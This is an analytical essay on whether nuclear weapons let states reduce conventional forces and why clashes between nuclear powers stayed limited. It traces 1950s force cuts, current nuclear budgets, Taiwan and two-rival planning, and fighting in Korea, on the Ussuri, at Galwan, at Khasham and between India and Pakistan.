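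In Britain the financial motive was even plainer. By 1957 defence had taken about a tenth of national output for five years. That March Duncan Sandys, the minister of defence, published a white paper that ended conscription and set out plans to cut the services by nearly half. The Army was to shrink to 165,000, with 49 regular infantry battalions instead of 64. Sandys also argued that Soviet ballistic missiles would soon be able to reach Britain from East Germany and that no defence could stop them, so he cancelled several fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Nuclear weapons were generally expected to decide any battle in Germany, so British troops there only had to act as a tripwire, which needed far fewer men. The Royal Navy escaped most of the cuts because Sandys still expected smaller wars far from Europe.

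Britain kept to its decision, which makes it the best case for claim 3. But for most of the Cold War it kept around 55,000 troops in Germany, far more than a token force, alongside much larger American and West German forces. It also still needed conventional forces outside Europe. British troops fought Indonesian forces in Borneo from 1963 to 1966. In 1981 another defence review proposed deep cuts to the surface fleet and the sale of the aircraft carrier *Invincible* to Australia. Within a year *Invincible* was sailing to the South Atlantic to help retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina.

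Nikita Khrushchev's cut was the largest of the three and the shortest-lived. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that missiles had made much of the military obsolete, including most of the air force and surface navy. He said the country could release 1.2 million of its 3.6 million servicemen. He expected to save 16 to 17 billion roubles a year and needed workers for industry. Senior officers objected, and two marshals who had opposed him soon lost their posts.

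Most of the missiles that Khrushchev planned to replace soldiers with did not exist yet. In 1960 the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach the United States. Relations with the West also worsened, though the plan had assumed they would stay calm. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the new American president, John F. Kennedy, raised defence spending in the spring of 1961 while Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. In July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the troop cut, which was about half complete, and raised the published defence budget by about a third.

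### Allies, Berlin and Cuba

The greatest difficulty for the United States was its promise to defend other countries. In *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, Van Hooft (2026) noted that European doubts about this promise grew after 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and showed that it could build missiles able to reach the United States.

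American deterrence depended in large part on conventional forces. Van Hooft argued that these forces, together with smaller nuclear weapons, gave a president options other than "surrender or suicide". The tripwire troops in Europe were such an important signal that allies saw any plan to move them as abandonment, and some began to reconsider their decision not to build nuclear weapons.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 made the problem urgent. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy did not want them to be his only possible response if the road to the city was blocked. In a speech on 25 July he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion and an increase in the Army from 875,000 soldiers to about a million. He also called up reservists. The East German government began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August, and neither side attacked the other.

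In the Cuban crisis of October 1962, Kennedy again turned first to conventional forces, ordering a naval blockade and assembling an invasion force of more than 100,000 troops. Khrushchev could not protect his ships in the Caribbean or reinforce his troops on the island. It is hard to know how much this weakness mattered, because the United States also had several times as many nuclear warheads, and both leaders were frightened of where the crisis was heading. Over the next two decades, the Soviet leadership built up its navy along with its nuclear arsenal rather than rely on missiles alone.

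Kennedy's government adopted flexible response, the alternative that Taylor had proposed. Under this strategy, NATO would meet an attack with conventional forces first, escalate deliberately to limited nuclear use if those forces were failing, and keep a general nuclear strike as the last resort. NATO did not formally accept it until 1967. West European governments had resisted for years, partly because they did not want to pay for larger armies and partly because a strong conventional defence might suggest to Moscow that a war could stay conventional and confined to Europe. As a compromise, NATO kept substantial armies but also about 7,000 American nuclear warheads in Europe, and it never ruled out using them first.

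### What nuclear weapons did save

NATO's history is good evidence that nuclear weapons could replace some soldiers. In 1952 its members agreed to raise 96 divisions, including reserves, by the end of 1954. They never came close, and Kapur counted fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955. The alliance relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the missing divisions. NATO governments believed this saved them a great deal of money and manpower, and the Soviet Union never invaded a member, though it may never have wanted to.

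According to van Hooft, Eisenhower thought that giving some allies their own nuclear weapons would be fair and would allow the United States to bring troops home from Europe. His administration and the next two considered schemes for sharing them, but the Soviet Union and West Germany's neighbours remembered the Second World War and would not accept a West German bomb.

North Korea may be a more recent example. It keeps more than a million people under arms but has put much of its effort into nuclear weapons and missiles. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, judged in its *2026 National Defense Strategy* that many of North Korea's conventional forces are old or badly maintained, though this could be due to poverty rather than a deliberate choice to rely on nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers with hostile neighbours have kept large armies. Israel still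 conscripts, and India and Pakistan have continued to modernise their conventional forces since their nuclear tests of 1998.

The weaker version of claim 3 is therefore fairly well supported. A nuclear-armed state can often manage with a smaller army than it would otherwise need, especially if it is defending its own territory or has allies with their own armies. Doing without a large army is much harder when it wants to protect other countries or fight far from home.

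### What nuclear powers buy now

Nuclear forces take up a small part of the American defence budget. For fiscal 2027 the War Department asked for $71.4 billion for the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, a little under 5 per cent of the $1.5 trillion total. Congressional committees have worked with smaller totals of $1.07 to $1.14 trillion, of which the same sum would be 6 to 7 per cent.

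These shares are approximate. The triad figure may not include the roughly $20 billion a year that the Energy Department spends on the warheads it builds, and it counts $6.1 billion for the B-21, a stealth bomber that can also carry conventional weapons. The estimated cost of Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, has risen from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*.

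The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) publishes the most widely cited estimates of spending that cover every nuclear power. Defense Daily's *U.S., Other Powers Increased Spending On Nuclear Weapons In 2025* reports ICAN's estimate that the world spent a record $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, of which the United States spent $69.2 billion. A rough comparison of ICAN's 2024 figures with SIPRI's totals for military spending that year suggests that Britain spent about 13 per cent of its military budget on nuclear weapons, France about 11 per cent, Russia about 5 per cent and China about 4 per cent. The Russian and Chinese figures are much less certain because neither government publishes a usable breakdown.

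Nuclear weapons can be important and still take up a small share of a military budget, because they are cheap compared with armies. Eisenhower and Sandys wanted them for that reason. The evidence against claim 3 is the size of the rest of the budget. Even Britain and France, which have fairly small forces, powerful allies and no hostile land neighbour, spend nearly nine-tenths of their military budgets on things other than nuclear weapons.

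### Europe after the American guarantee

The three nuclear powers in NATO have about 4,200 warheads in their military stockpiles, and the alliance is still rebuilding its conventional forces. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the members agreed to work towards spending 5 per cent of GDP on security, with 3.5 per cent for core military needs and 1.5 per cent for related purposes. NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would reach the old target of 2 per cent that year, and that Poland would spend about 4.5 per cent.

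Part of the reason is that the United States wants to do less. The Department of War called on European allies to take "primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defense", with more limited American support. It justified this by pointing out that the other NATO members have a combined economy of $26 trillion, against Russia's $2 trillion. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, noted that the prospect of a conventional war with Russia no longer has much influence on the size of American forces. The United States would keep protecting Europe with its nuclear arsenal.

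This division of labour resembles the one Eisenhower wanted, and it revives the old problem. Van Hooft argued that a smaller American role in conventional defence would also weaken the nuclear guarantee, because the United States would have less at stake in a European war. Washington had already damaged its credibility by threatening to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron responded with a doctrine of "forward deterrence", which includes a larger French arsenal and joint exercises with allies. But van Hooft thought the most concrete result of these doubts was the large number of long-range precision weapons that European and Asian states are buying to fill the gap. Some of these states are using conventional weapons to replace a nuclear promise, whereas governments in the 1950s tried to replace conventional forces with nuclear weapons.

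The older kind of substitution still has supporters. Peters and Glickman (2026), in *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, expected American and allied conventional rearmament to mature only in the mid-2030s and worried that Russia, China or North Korea might act before then. They proposed filling the gap with theatre nuclear forces (shorter-range weapons meant for use within one region) and with conversions of existing systems, because new ones would take too long. Eisenhower had hoped to make such savings permanent, whereas Peters and Glickman wanted nuclear weapons to cover the period until the conventional forces were ready.

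### Preparing for a war over Taiwan

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, yet both are preparing for a conventional war in the western Pacific. American plans concentrate on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The Department of War promised a "strong denial defense" there. This is deterrence by denial, and it depends mainly on ships, aircraft, missiles and bases. The United States would have little need for such a defense if the threat of nuclear punishment were enough to protect Taiwan.

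China has also chosen not to rely on nuclear weapons alone. *The Indo-Pacific Stability-Instability Paradox*, written when China had an estimated 290 warheads, described how it was building forces that could fight and win a conventional war against the United States, although its arsenal already guaranteed its survival. Missiles that could hit air bases and aircraft carriers had done the most to improve its position. The article also found that most Chinese experts were confident that a conventional war would not turn nuclear. If Chinese leaders share that confidence, it fits Snyder's argument that secure arsenals make conventional war look safer.

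Since then China has expanded both its nuclear and conventional forces. Its nuclear arsenal has more than doubled, and the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* cited an official American projection of about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. An article from the US Air Force's Air University said conventional deterrence in the region has a gap because China produces more weapons, the United States lacks shipbuilding capacity, and American forces would have to cross an ocean to fight.

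Chinese experts may be too confident about escalation. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation ran Azure Dragon, an exercise on nuclear conflict between China and the United States, and followed it with AI simulations. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reported that a limited nuclear war could grow out of intense conventional fighting over Taiwan, with both sides tempted to escalate but anxious to avoid an unlimited exchange. An exercise can show that such a path is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

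### Two nuclear rivals at once

American planners now worry about fighting China and Russia at the same time. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2021 that the country was facing two nuclear-capable peers for the first time in its history, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In October 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published *Charting the New Nuclear Age*, a study of the problem commissioned by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Vladimir Ovchinsky gives a detailed account of the findings in Russian in *На пути к новой ядерной эре* (Овчинский, 2026).

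The researchers reviewed the literature, held a small workshop and worked out a framework for building scenarios in which the United States confronts both rivals. They then wrote one hypothetical scenario and ran it as a tabletop exercise, with selected experts playing the governments involved.

The experts playing Russia and China did not coordinate, but each took advantage of the situation, and their combined actions overstretched the American side. Both escalated gradually and stayed below the level of direct combat with American forces, for example by slowly widening blockades. The American players had few ways to undo these gains without making the conflict more dangerous. The study concluded that long, less intense conflicts in two regions are more likely than two simultaneous all-out wars, partly because nuclear arsenals give all sides a strong reason to control escalation. This fits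 poorly with Schram's suggestion that a nuclear-armed state might reduce its risk by winning quickly.

The exercise also revealed a conflict between nuclear and conventional missions. Strategic bombers were the only visible American nuclear force in the Pacific. Commanders needed them both for conventional strikes and to signal that the United States might use nuclear weapons, but there were not enough aircraft for both. The signals also did not work well. American leaders did not explain the bombers' movements in public, neither side clearly understood what the movements meant, and the opposing players did not change their plans. Homeland defence drew on the same scarce forces, and refuelling aircraft would probably be overstretched as well.

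Eisenhower and Khrushchev assumed that nuclear forces would free resources for other uses, but in the exercise, nuclear deterrence tied up bombers that the conventional campaign needed. The usual form of claim 3 leaves out this difficulty. It is uncertain how general the result is, because it comes from one scenario that the researchers designed, and a force with more kinds of nuclear weapon in the Pacific might not have had to choose between deterrence and the conventional campaign.

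The study recommended expanding both nuclear and conventional forces. Ovchinsky reported that the Air Force could buy more stealth bombers and tankers, and that the Pentagon should examine theatre nuclear weapons that it could base in the region on land, on ships or with tactical aircraft. The Pentagon should also plan for long operations in two regions instead of assuming that a crisis between great powers would be short. The researchers left open whether allies in one region would accept an American decision to deal with the other region first.

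## Why did the fighting in Korea, on the Ussuri and in the Himalayas stay limited?

Claim 1, that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other, has been false since November 1950, when Soviet pilots began fighting American ones over North Korea, fifteen months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri river in 1969, American forces killed Russian contractors in Syria in 2018, and Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Himalayas in 2020.

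None of these fights grew into a general war between the nuclear powers involved. Fear of nuclear weapons is the obvious explanation, but governments also hold back when their conventional forces are too weak for a bigger war or when what they are fighting over is not worth one.

### Korea, 1950 to 1953

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. An American-led force under the United Nations flag drove the invaders back and by late October was nearing the Chinese border. China then sent several hundred thousand soldiers, whom it called volunteers, and they pushed the UN forces south of Seoul in January 1951. By that summer the front had settled close to where the war began, and it moved little during two years of armistice talks. About 36,500 Americans died, and China officially counts about 198,000 of its own dead. The war probably killed more than two million people in all, including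 Korean civilians.

The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 1,100 by 1953. The Soviet Union had perhaps five in 1950 and 120 in 1953, and its bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. China had no nuclear weapons when it attacked American forces in Korea.

The Soviet Union fought the United States in the air over Korea, and no two nuclear powers have fought a longer air war since. Stalin sent fighter units to protect the bridges over the Yalu river, on the border between China and Korea, and the airfields and a hydroelectric station nearby. The *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), their commander's account, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists more than 60,000 sorties and the loss of 110 pilots and 319 aircraft. It also claims 1,097 enemy aircraft shot down, which is far too many. More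 than 500 of these were supposedly F-86 fighters, but the US Air Force counted only 78 F-86s lost in air combat.

The corps' first orders kept it close to the Yalu and inside the Korean coastline. It later covered North Korean targets up to 75 km away. Until mid-1951 it had no more than 60 crews available for combat, though partly because there were too few airfields. After that it had 120 to 150.

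Soviet commanders dressed the pilots in Chinese uniforms and marked their aircraft as Chinese or North Korean. They also told the pilots not to fly over the sea or the front line, where the Americans might capture anyone they shot down. According to *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stalin probably thought he could keep the crews secret, although historians still know little about the high-level planning. But the Milwaukee Independent reported that the Soviet military made little attempt to hide the pilots' graves in China and decorated the headstones with aviation emblems.

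American intelligence soon heard Russian on the radio, but Washington kept quiet as well. Paul Nitze, then the State Department's head of policy planning, later explained that the public would have expected the government to do something about it. In November 1952 the US Navy pilot Royce Williams fought Soviet fighters from the Vladivostok area, and his superiors ordered him to tell nobody. The concealment spared both governments public pressure to retaliate, though it did not fool either of them for long.

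Each side also avoided attacking some of the other's bases. American pilots were not supposed to attack the Chinese airfields that the Soviet pilots used. Some did cross the Yalu, though, and the Soviet commander complained of American "hunters" around the airfields. Communist aircraft rarely attacked the ports and air bases in South Korea and left those in Japan alone.

Fear of nuclear weapons explains Soviet restraint better than American restraint. In October 1950 Stalin wrote to Mao that if a big war was unavoidable, it would be better to have it now than in a few years. But he acted cautiously, and the American nuclear advantage gave him good reason to. Truman was more worried about conventional weakness. A war against China would have tied down troops that he wanted in Europe, where NATO was weak, and his military advisers wanted to keep scarce atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet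 Union. His allies objected too. When Truman said on 30 November 1950 that use of the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to argue against it. The two Koreas were fighting for survival, so low stakes cannot explain their behaviour, though they might explain why the superpowers held back.

### Did nuclear hints bring the armistice?

By early 1953 the main remaining dispute was over prisoners. China and North Korea wanted all of theirs back, and the United States refused to return men who did not want to go. On 20 May Eisenhower and his advisers accepted a plan to extend the war into China and use nuclear weapons if the talks failed. The next day Dulles told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that without an armistice the United States would probably fight harder and might widen the war. Dulles expected Nehru to pass this on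 to Beijing. The two sides settled the prisoner question on 8 June and signed the armistice on 27 July. Eisenhower and Dulles both later said that the nuclear threat had worked.

The order of events counts against the claim that a nuclear threat, passed to China through Nehru, ended the Korean War. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and two weeks later the new Soviet leaders decided to end the war. On 30 March the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to let a neutral state take charge of prisoners who refused to go home. This was the most important concession, and Zhou made it seven weeks before Dulles met Nehru. Nehru also denied passing on any threat.

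Some evidence still supports Eisenhower's view. Chinese leaders had expected him to escalate since his election, so they may have been worried even before the hints, and they settled the last details soon after the May warnings. But the United States had also softened its terms in late May and had just begun bombing the dams that watered North Korea's rice fields, and China and North Korea were exhausted. The hints may have hurried the final agreement a little, which is weak support for claim 4, that nuclear weapons let a state get its way by threat.

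### The Ussuri, 1969

The Soviet Union and China, former allies, disputed hundreds of islands in the rivers along their border. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the research institute CNA, uses Chinese and Russian sources to reconstruct how a fight over one of these islands became a nuclear crisis.

By 1969 the Soviet Union had between 27 and 34 divisions in the border areas, up from 14 in 1965, and had deployed nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. China had about 59 divisions, with more men but far fewer tanks, guns and vehicles than the Soviet force. The nuclear balance was more lopsided. The Soviet Union had more than 10,000 warheads, while the CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers.

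On the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island that the Russians call Damansky. The next morning another 20 to 30 walked across the ice in plain view, shouting Maoist slogans. When Soviet border guards came to send them away, as they usually did, the front row of Chinese stepped aside, the row behind opened fire, and the hidden soldiers joined in. The ambush killed 31 Soviet border guards.

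Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. He meant the ambush as a single sharp lesson, and his commanders had orders to fight quickly and avoid getting entangled. Soviet leaders thought it showed that China had become dangerously aggressive. On 15 March the two sides fought on the same island for nine hours, in a battle that the Soviet side probably started. China used about 2,000 men. The Soviet side used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds and brought in a new rocket launcher, the Grad. Nobody knows how many died. Gerson noted that a historian had put the casualties at 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese in one publication and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another.

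Mao then told the army to stop fighting, and the Soviet government tried to negotiate. On 21 March Premier Alexei Kosygin rang Beijing on a direct line, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Moscow was also broadcasting threats in Mandarin about its nuclear rockets, then denied making the threats. Chinese leaders paid little attention, and Zhou thought the threats were for show.

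China's leaders began to take the threat of a major Soviet attack seriously in August 1969. On the 13th, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, thousands of kilometres west of the Ussuri. Five days later a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about such an attack. China immediately began preparing for war. On 10 September Mao agreed to a meeting between the Chinese and Soviet premiers, who met at Beijing airport the next day.

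China tried to deter a nuclear strike mainly with its army, because its leaders did not trust their few missiles to survive. Zhou told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. The episode is strong evidence against claim 3, that a nuclear-armed state does not need strong conventional forces, at least for a state whose arsenal is small and vulnerable.

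Historians disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China. A Hoover Institution essay said that Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike. Gerson found no evidence of this and thought the threats were meant to make China negotiate, though Soviet planners may have more seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. Shevchenko reported that the defence minister wanted a massive nuclear attack and that another senior officer argued against even a limited one.

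The most dangerous moment came after China had agreed to negotiate. Its leaders came to believe that the plane bringing the Soviet delegation might carry nuclear weapons. Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing, and on 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert without first getting Mao's approval. The plane landed without incident, and talks opened on 20 October.

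Low stakes and a lack of interest in a larger war best explain why the March battles stayed small. According to Gerson, the nuclear balance played no part in Mao's decision to attack. The case therefore fits neither reading of the stability-instability paradox well. China attacked despite having the weaker arsenal and equipment, as Kapur's reading predicts, but Mao was not relying on Soviet fear of escalation to protect him. By the autumn, fear of nuclear attack had become the main influence on China, while the Soviet Union had to consider both the Chinese army and the chance that a few Chinese missiles would survive a Soviet strike.

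The outcome is better evidence for claim 4 than Korea is. Gerson called it a rare success for nuclear compellence because Soviet threats got China to negotiate after it had ignored or obstructed several earlier offers. The Soviet Union gained little else from the threats. The negotiations lasted for decades, and a 1991 agreement gave Zhenbao to China.

### The Himalayas, 2020

India and China have never agreed on their border, and each patrols up to where it believes the Line of Actual Control between their forces runs. In 2020 China had about 320 nuclear warheads and India about 150. That spring Chinese troops moved up to the line in eastern Ladakh, and India sent reinforcements. Local commanders met on 6 June, and SIPRI noted that a pullback was already under way when soldiers clashed in the Galwan valley on the night of 15 June.

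Indian and Chinese soldiers fought for several hours in the dark, more than 4,000 metres up, with stones, steel poles and bamboo studded with nails. Singh, in *The Road Ahead from Galwan*, puts their number at nearly 600 in all, while Banerjee puts it at more than 900 on each side. Banerjee also wrote that most of the dead had fallen from cliffs into the valley and river. India lost 20 men. China admitted to four deaths only in February 2021 (Hong Kong Free Press, *China confirms four died in June clash on India border*, 2021). Higher figures, including an American one of 35 Chinese casualties, remain unconfirmed. Each government said that the other's troops had crossed the Line of Actual Control.

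When Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Himalayas, nobody fired a shot. Liu's *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?* traces this to a 1996 agreement that "neither side shall open fire" near the line of actual control. The two governments made that agreement before there was any declared nuclear balance between them, since India did not openly become a nuclear power until 1998.

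The rule weakened after the clash. India gave its soldiers permission to use weapons, according to The Strategist's *Fighting a war in the nuclear shadow*. In September 2020, troops fired warning shots on the border for the first time in decades. Both armies brought in large reinforcements. Chadha (2024) reported in *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* that more than 100,000 troops were still deployed at the end of 2024.

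Chadha described how India and China negotiated a disengagement. Ministers and national leaders set the general terms, a working group of diplomats and officers turned them into steps, and the corps commanders, who met 21 times, carried out those steps. By September 2022 the two sides had pulled back from four places. China was then unwilling to pull back from the last two, Depsang and Demchok, which it regarded as older disputes to be discussed in routine border management. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrols there, and in December India announced that troops had disengaged at all the disputed points.

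The Hindustan Times estimated from an Indian defence ministry report that China still kept 40,000 to 50,000 troops along the Line of Actual Control in 2025, and as many again in training areas further back. Face-offs began in Arunachal Pradesh, at the eastern end of the border, in late July 2026. Chinese soldiers pitched tents within 6 or 7 km of where India places the line, according to The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off*, but by October there were no reports of violence. The commanders finished nearly ten days of talks in November.

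Nuclear weapons explain little of the restraint at Galwan itself. Neither government threatened to use them, and both have pledged not to use them first, though India's pledge has exceptions. The two sides were fighting over patrol routes and a few valleys, and soldiers already had a rule to follow. The border had also been fairly quiet from the late 1960s to the 1990s, when only China had a declared arsenal. The reasons neither government escalated afterwards are less clear. Fear of nuclear war may have contributed, but so would the likely losses and expense of a mountain war that neither army could expect to win quickly.

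### Syria, 2018

On the night of 7 February 2018, about 500 fighters loyal to the Syrian government, including Russians from the Wagner Group, a private military company, advanced on a gas plant near Khasham in eastern Syria. About 40 American special operations troops were in the area with Kurdish-led allies. The United States and Russia together had more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

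American officers called their Russian counterparts on a hotline the two militaries used to avoid accidents, and the Russians said the force was not theirs. When it opened fire with tanks and artillery, American aircraft, drones and rocket launchers attacked it for about three hours. No Americans died. Estimates of Russian deaths range from a handful to well over a hundred, and the Russian government at first acknowledged only about five.

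The defence secretary, James Mattis, later told the Senate that he had ordered the destruction of the force after the Russian command disowned it. This deniability let the Americans hit the contractors much harder than they would have hit Russian soldiers, and let Moscow accept the loss without retaliating. A gas plant was not worth a war to either government, and Russia's small contingent in Syria could not have won one. The battle is only a partial exception to claim 1, since Russia's own armed forces stayed out of it.

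### How the limits worked

| | Deniability | Area | Weapons and targets left out | Channel for talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea (Soviet-American air war) | Soviet pilots flew in disguise and Washington kept quiet | Mostly North Korea near the Yalu | Nuclear weapons, and most bases outside Korea | Armistice talks from July 1951 |
| Ussuri | None | One island, then other parts of the border | Nuclear weapons | Direct line refused in March; premiers met in September |
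| Galwan | None, though China hid its deaths for eight months | One valley | Firearms and explosives | Commanders, diplomats and ministers |
| Khasham | Russia disowned the contractors | Around one gas plant | Russian aircraft and air defences | Military hotline |

Confining the fighting to a small area was the only limit that the governments used in every conflict without much difficulty. This limit could also hold after one side broke it by mistake. In October 1950 two American fighters strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok, about 100 km from the Korean border. The United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union only protested.

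Channels for talks were better at ending fights than at preventing them. The Galwan clash came nine days after the generals agreed to settle matters peacefully, and the hotline in Syria did not stop the attack. In 1969 one side would not use the line that existed. A channel between capitals also could not control what troops did on the ground. According to a declassified document in the National Security Archive, an American official warned a Soviet diplomat in 1969 that the fighting could escalate if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision.

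The Ussuri crisis also raises a problem for the Modern War Institute argument that a government fighting for a lesser interest does not really contemplate nuclear escalation. Zhenbao Island was a very minor stake, and Mao wanted only one short battle. Seven months later his government had fled the capital and put its missiles on alert, because the quarrel had shifted from the island to whether the Soviet Union meant to destroy China's nuclear forces.

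## What do the clashes between India and Pakistan show?

India and Pakistan are the only nuclear powers that have deliberately bombed each other's territory from the air. They did it in 2019 and, on a much larger scale, in 2025. They had fought wars in 1947-48, 1965 and 1971, before either openly built a nuclear arsenal. Two of those wars were over Kashmir, a mostly Muslim region that both countries claim. A military boundary called the Line of Control divides it between them. India won the 1971 war decisively, and for almost two decades afterwards Pakistan left Kashmir alone.

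India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. If claim 1 is true and nuclear-armed states do not fight each other, the fighting between them should have ended then.

| | Trigger | Weapons and reach | Deaths | Nuclear signals | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized Indian mountain posts | Infantry, artillery and aircraft, up to 12 km inside Indian-held territory | More than 1,000 soldiers | Veiled Pakistani threat | Pakistan withdrew |
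| 2001-02 | Militants attacked India's parliament, then an army camp | About a million troops at the border, with shelling | No battle, but 798 Indian casualties | Threats from both sides, missile tests | Pakistani pledge to stop infiltration |
| 2016 | Militants attacked an army camp at Uri | Indian commando raids just across the Line of Control | 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, two Pakistani soldiers, unknown number of militants | Almost none | Pakistan denied the raids |
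| 2019 | Car bomb at Pulwama | Air strike beyond Kashmir, then an air battle | At least 40 at Pulwama, few afterwards | Pakistan publicised a meeting of its nuclear command | Pakistan returned a captured pilot |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Missiles and drones against air bases in both countries | Roughly 80 by the governments' counts of their own dead | Reported meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command, later denied | Ceasefire after four days |

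### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised to reduce the risk of war. By then, Pakistani soldiers disguised as militants were moving into posts left empty for the winter on the Indian side of the Line of Control, near the town of Kargil. They took a strip 150 km long and 8 to 12 km deep, according to Kapur, and could fire on the road that supplied Indian troops further north.

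India discovered them in May. It raised its strength in the sector from fewer than 10 battalions to more than 50, and its infantry retook the mountains peak by peak. It also used its air force, but ordered pilots to stay on the Indian side of the line, which left them more exposed to fire from the ground. India lost two jets and a helicopter in the first few days.

On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. A spokesman soon denied that Ahmad had meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then an official at the US National Security Council, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of nuclear preparations. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), a history of these crises by the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood, reports that Pervez Musharraf, the Pakistani army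 chief who planned the operation, denied there had been any such preparations.

India kept attacking. Sharif flew to Washington in early July to ask for help, but President Bill Clinton told him to withdraw his troops. Pakistan had hoped that the danger of nuclear war would bring in outside powers on its side. The danger did bring in the United States, but on India's side, and Pakistan gave up everything it had seized. This counts against claim 4, that nuclear weapons let a state get its way by threat.

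### The mobilisation of 2001-02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament while it was in session and killed several guards. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men, close training camps and stop fighters from crossing into Kashmir. India sent 500,000 troops to the border to back up these demands. Pakistan also sent troops, and the two armies stayed there until October 2002.

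*Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (Kapur, 2008) describes two attacks that India planned in 2002 but did not carry out. In January, India considered hitting training camps and taking land in Pakistani Kashmir. In May, militants killed more than 30 people at an army camp at Kaluchak, mostly soldiers' wives and children. India then planned to send three armoured corps into the desert of southern Pakistan to destroy Pakistani forces there.

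Nuclear threats were more open than at Kargil. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, said that India could survive a nuclear strike and hit back, after which "Pakistan would be finished". Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, told a German magazine that his country might use the bomb as a last resort. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning, was more careful, telling two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence were at stake. One of the conditions he listed was the loss of a large part of its territory. Pakistan also tested several missiles in late May, but told India beforehand.

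The crisis eased in June, when Musharraf promised the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, that he would permanently end infiltration into Indian Kashmir. India never got the twenty men it had demanded. The mobilisation had cost India about $1.5 billion, and many of the 798 casualties came from accidents.

Indian officers mostly blamed their own forces' slow deployment. India had about twice as many combat aircraft as Pakistan and 1.7 times as many tanks, but its attacking forces were based far from the border. By the estimates Kapur used, India would need three weeks to bring 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21, and about six weeks to bring 28. In that time, Pakistan could prepare and the United States could pressure the Indian government.

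India did not use force after the next major attack either. In November 2008, ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen killed about 170 people in Mumbai. Sood spoke to people in Delhi at the time and found them divided over why India held back. Some thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred the government. Others said that India could not hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders, and that it could do Pakistan more harm by isolating it diplomatically.

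### The raids of 2016 and the air strikes of 2019

Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised a tougher policy. On 18 September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at a camp in Uri, in Indian Kashmir. Ten days later five Indian commando teams crossed the Line of Control, attacked places where militants gathered before infiltrating, and returned before dawn. India had made such raids before, but this time it announced them.

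Pakistan denied that a raid had taken place and said two of its soldiers had died in ordinary cross-border shelling. Indian media reported between 30 and 70 dead militants, but the Indian government produced no evidence. The denial was useful to both sides because it meant Pakistan's government did not have to retaliate. Sood counted no nuclear signalling in this crisis, although Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that month that Pakistan had not built its tactical nuclear weapons for show.

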